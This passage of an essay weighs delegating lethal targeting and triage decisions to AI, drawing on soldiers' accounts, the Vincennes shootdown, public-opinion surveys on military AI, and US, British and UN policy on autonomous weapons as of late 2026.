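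Arkin's comparison between machines and soldiers also leaves out soldiers assisted by machines. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports, but should not make such decisions in close ground combat.

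His story shows someone answering for a mistake, but it is poor evidence that people make fewer mistakes than machines. A better example came up at the congressional hearing. In Kirkuk in 2004, the squad leader Nick Ellison met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's face and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. It would be difficult to write a rule in advance that let a machine do the same.

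Ramos concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse them. The commander's aircraft is in that kind of setting. But aircraft can be hard to identify even in an uncluttered sky. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down.

Accuracy and speed are reasons to let a machine judge what an aircraft is and when to launch, but not to let it decide how many passengers' lives to risk for the crew, what kinds of target are allowed, or when its permission ends. People can make those decisions days beforehand, so delegating them would save no time. They are also the decisions the families would most want a person to answer for.

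### Rescue and triage

Almost nobody objects that Auto GCAS violates a pilot's dignity by pulling the aircraft out of a dive. The system takes over to save the pilot's life, it usually puts nobody else at risk, and pilots know about it before they take off. The dignity objection to delegation must therefore be to something more specific than machines making life-and-death decisions.

Triage is harder to classify. If a medic's AI treats one casualty first and another dies waiting, the AI did not cause the fatal wound. Many philosophers think killing someone is worse than letting them die, and on that view triage is easier to justify delegating than firing a missile. Delay can also kill, which strengthens the case for delegating to a fast machine. But if the AI takes a ventilator from one patient to give to another, its decision is closer to killing.

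The casualty ranked second for treatment has also not agreed to the machine's priorities, and the family may want someone to explain and defend the decision. If the AI ranks patients by medical urgency, as the Geneva rule requires, there is at least a reason that applies to everyone. Whoever sets the AI's priorities should have to answer for them, just as a commander should answer for her firing rules.

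### What people accept

People object to machines making moral decisions in general, not only decisions to kill. Bigman and Gray reported nine studies of Americans and Canadians in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). In one, participants read about a drone strike that missed a terrorist and killed four children. They rated how acceptable it was for the decision-maker to make such a choice, on a scale from 1 to 5. A computer scored 1.69 and a human officer 2.97. People still preferred the officer when the strike succeeded.

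They felt much the same about medicine. A computer that decided on risky surgery that saved a child from paralysis scored 2.71, while a doctor who made the same decision scored 3.43. Of 100 people asked who should decide about the surgery, 64 chose a doctor advised by the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and four chose the computer alone.

When participants could compare the doctor and the computer directly, many more chose the computer if it performed better. If both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the computer, but if the computer's rate was 95%, 72% did. When each participant rated only one of them, a higher success rate made no significant difference. A commander who wants the public to accept her system would therefore have to publish her own error rate next to the machine's, which armed forces may be reluctant to do.

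These studies came before most people had used a capable AI. In early 2026, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three of the uses involved lethal force and three didn't, and within each group the uses gave AI progressively more authority. The table shows the average ratings in four of the countries.

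| Use of AI | UK | US | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 | 5.40 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 5.33 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 | 5.36 |
| Identifying targets for future air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 | 5.38 |
| Suggesting attacks during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 | 5.28 |
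| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 | 5.06 |

Fully autonomous lethal force had the lowest average support in all nine countries, but that average fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain. The best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society in general.

The same people also agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, which seems to contradict their other answer. The average was 6.05 out of 7 among Americans and 6.13 among Britons. One explanation is that the item about autonomous force described a defence system that destroys enemy units on a battlefield and didn't mention civilians. People may hold a firm principle but relax it when they picture an enemy attack. An item about a system that might hit an airliner would probably have scored lower.

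The averages may also overstate support, because people across the survey who gave no ratings tended to be more opposed in principle to lethal autonomy. More than a quarter of French respondents said they couldn't judge any of the six uses, compared with about 7% in China. A government can learn from the survey what voters will tolerate, but not whether those voters are right.

### The rules in late 2026

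American policy still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than a person's approval of every shot. Kahn defends the wording because it makes clear that people remain responsible when a weapon is autonomous. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a commander has broken the policy. The Pentagon has also weakened some of the institutions that could help. Military Times reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found it had lost or reassigned staff who worked on reducing civilian harm, had stopped funding a data platform for that work, and was no longer convening the senior committee in charge.

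British defence officials are considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. One official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". That is a good reason to prepare for fast attacks, and perhaps to automate the defence against them, but not a good reason to let machines choose targets when a person has time to do it. Other NATO countries are having the same debate. The survey found less support for autonomous killing in Britain than in any other country it covered.

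No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, although the existing law of war applies to them. On 21 November 2026, a review conference of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument. The group can recommend making it binding, but the conference did not commit to that. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a new measure. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity.
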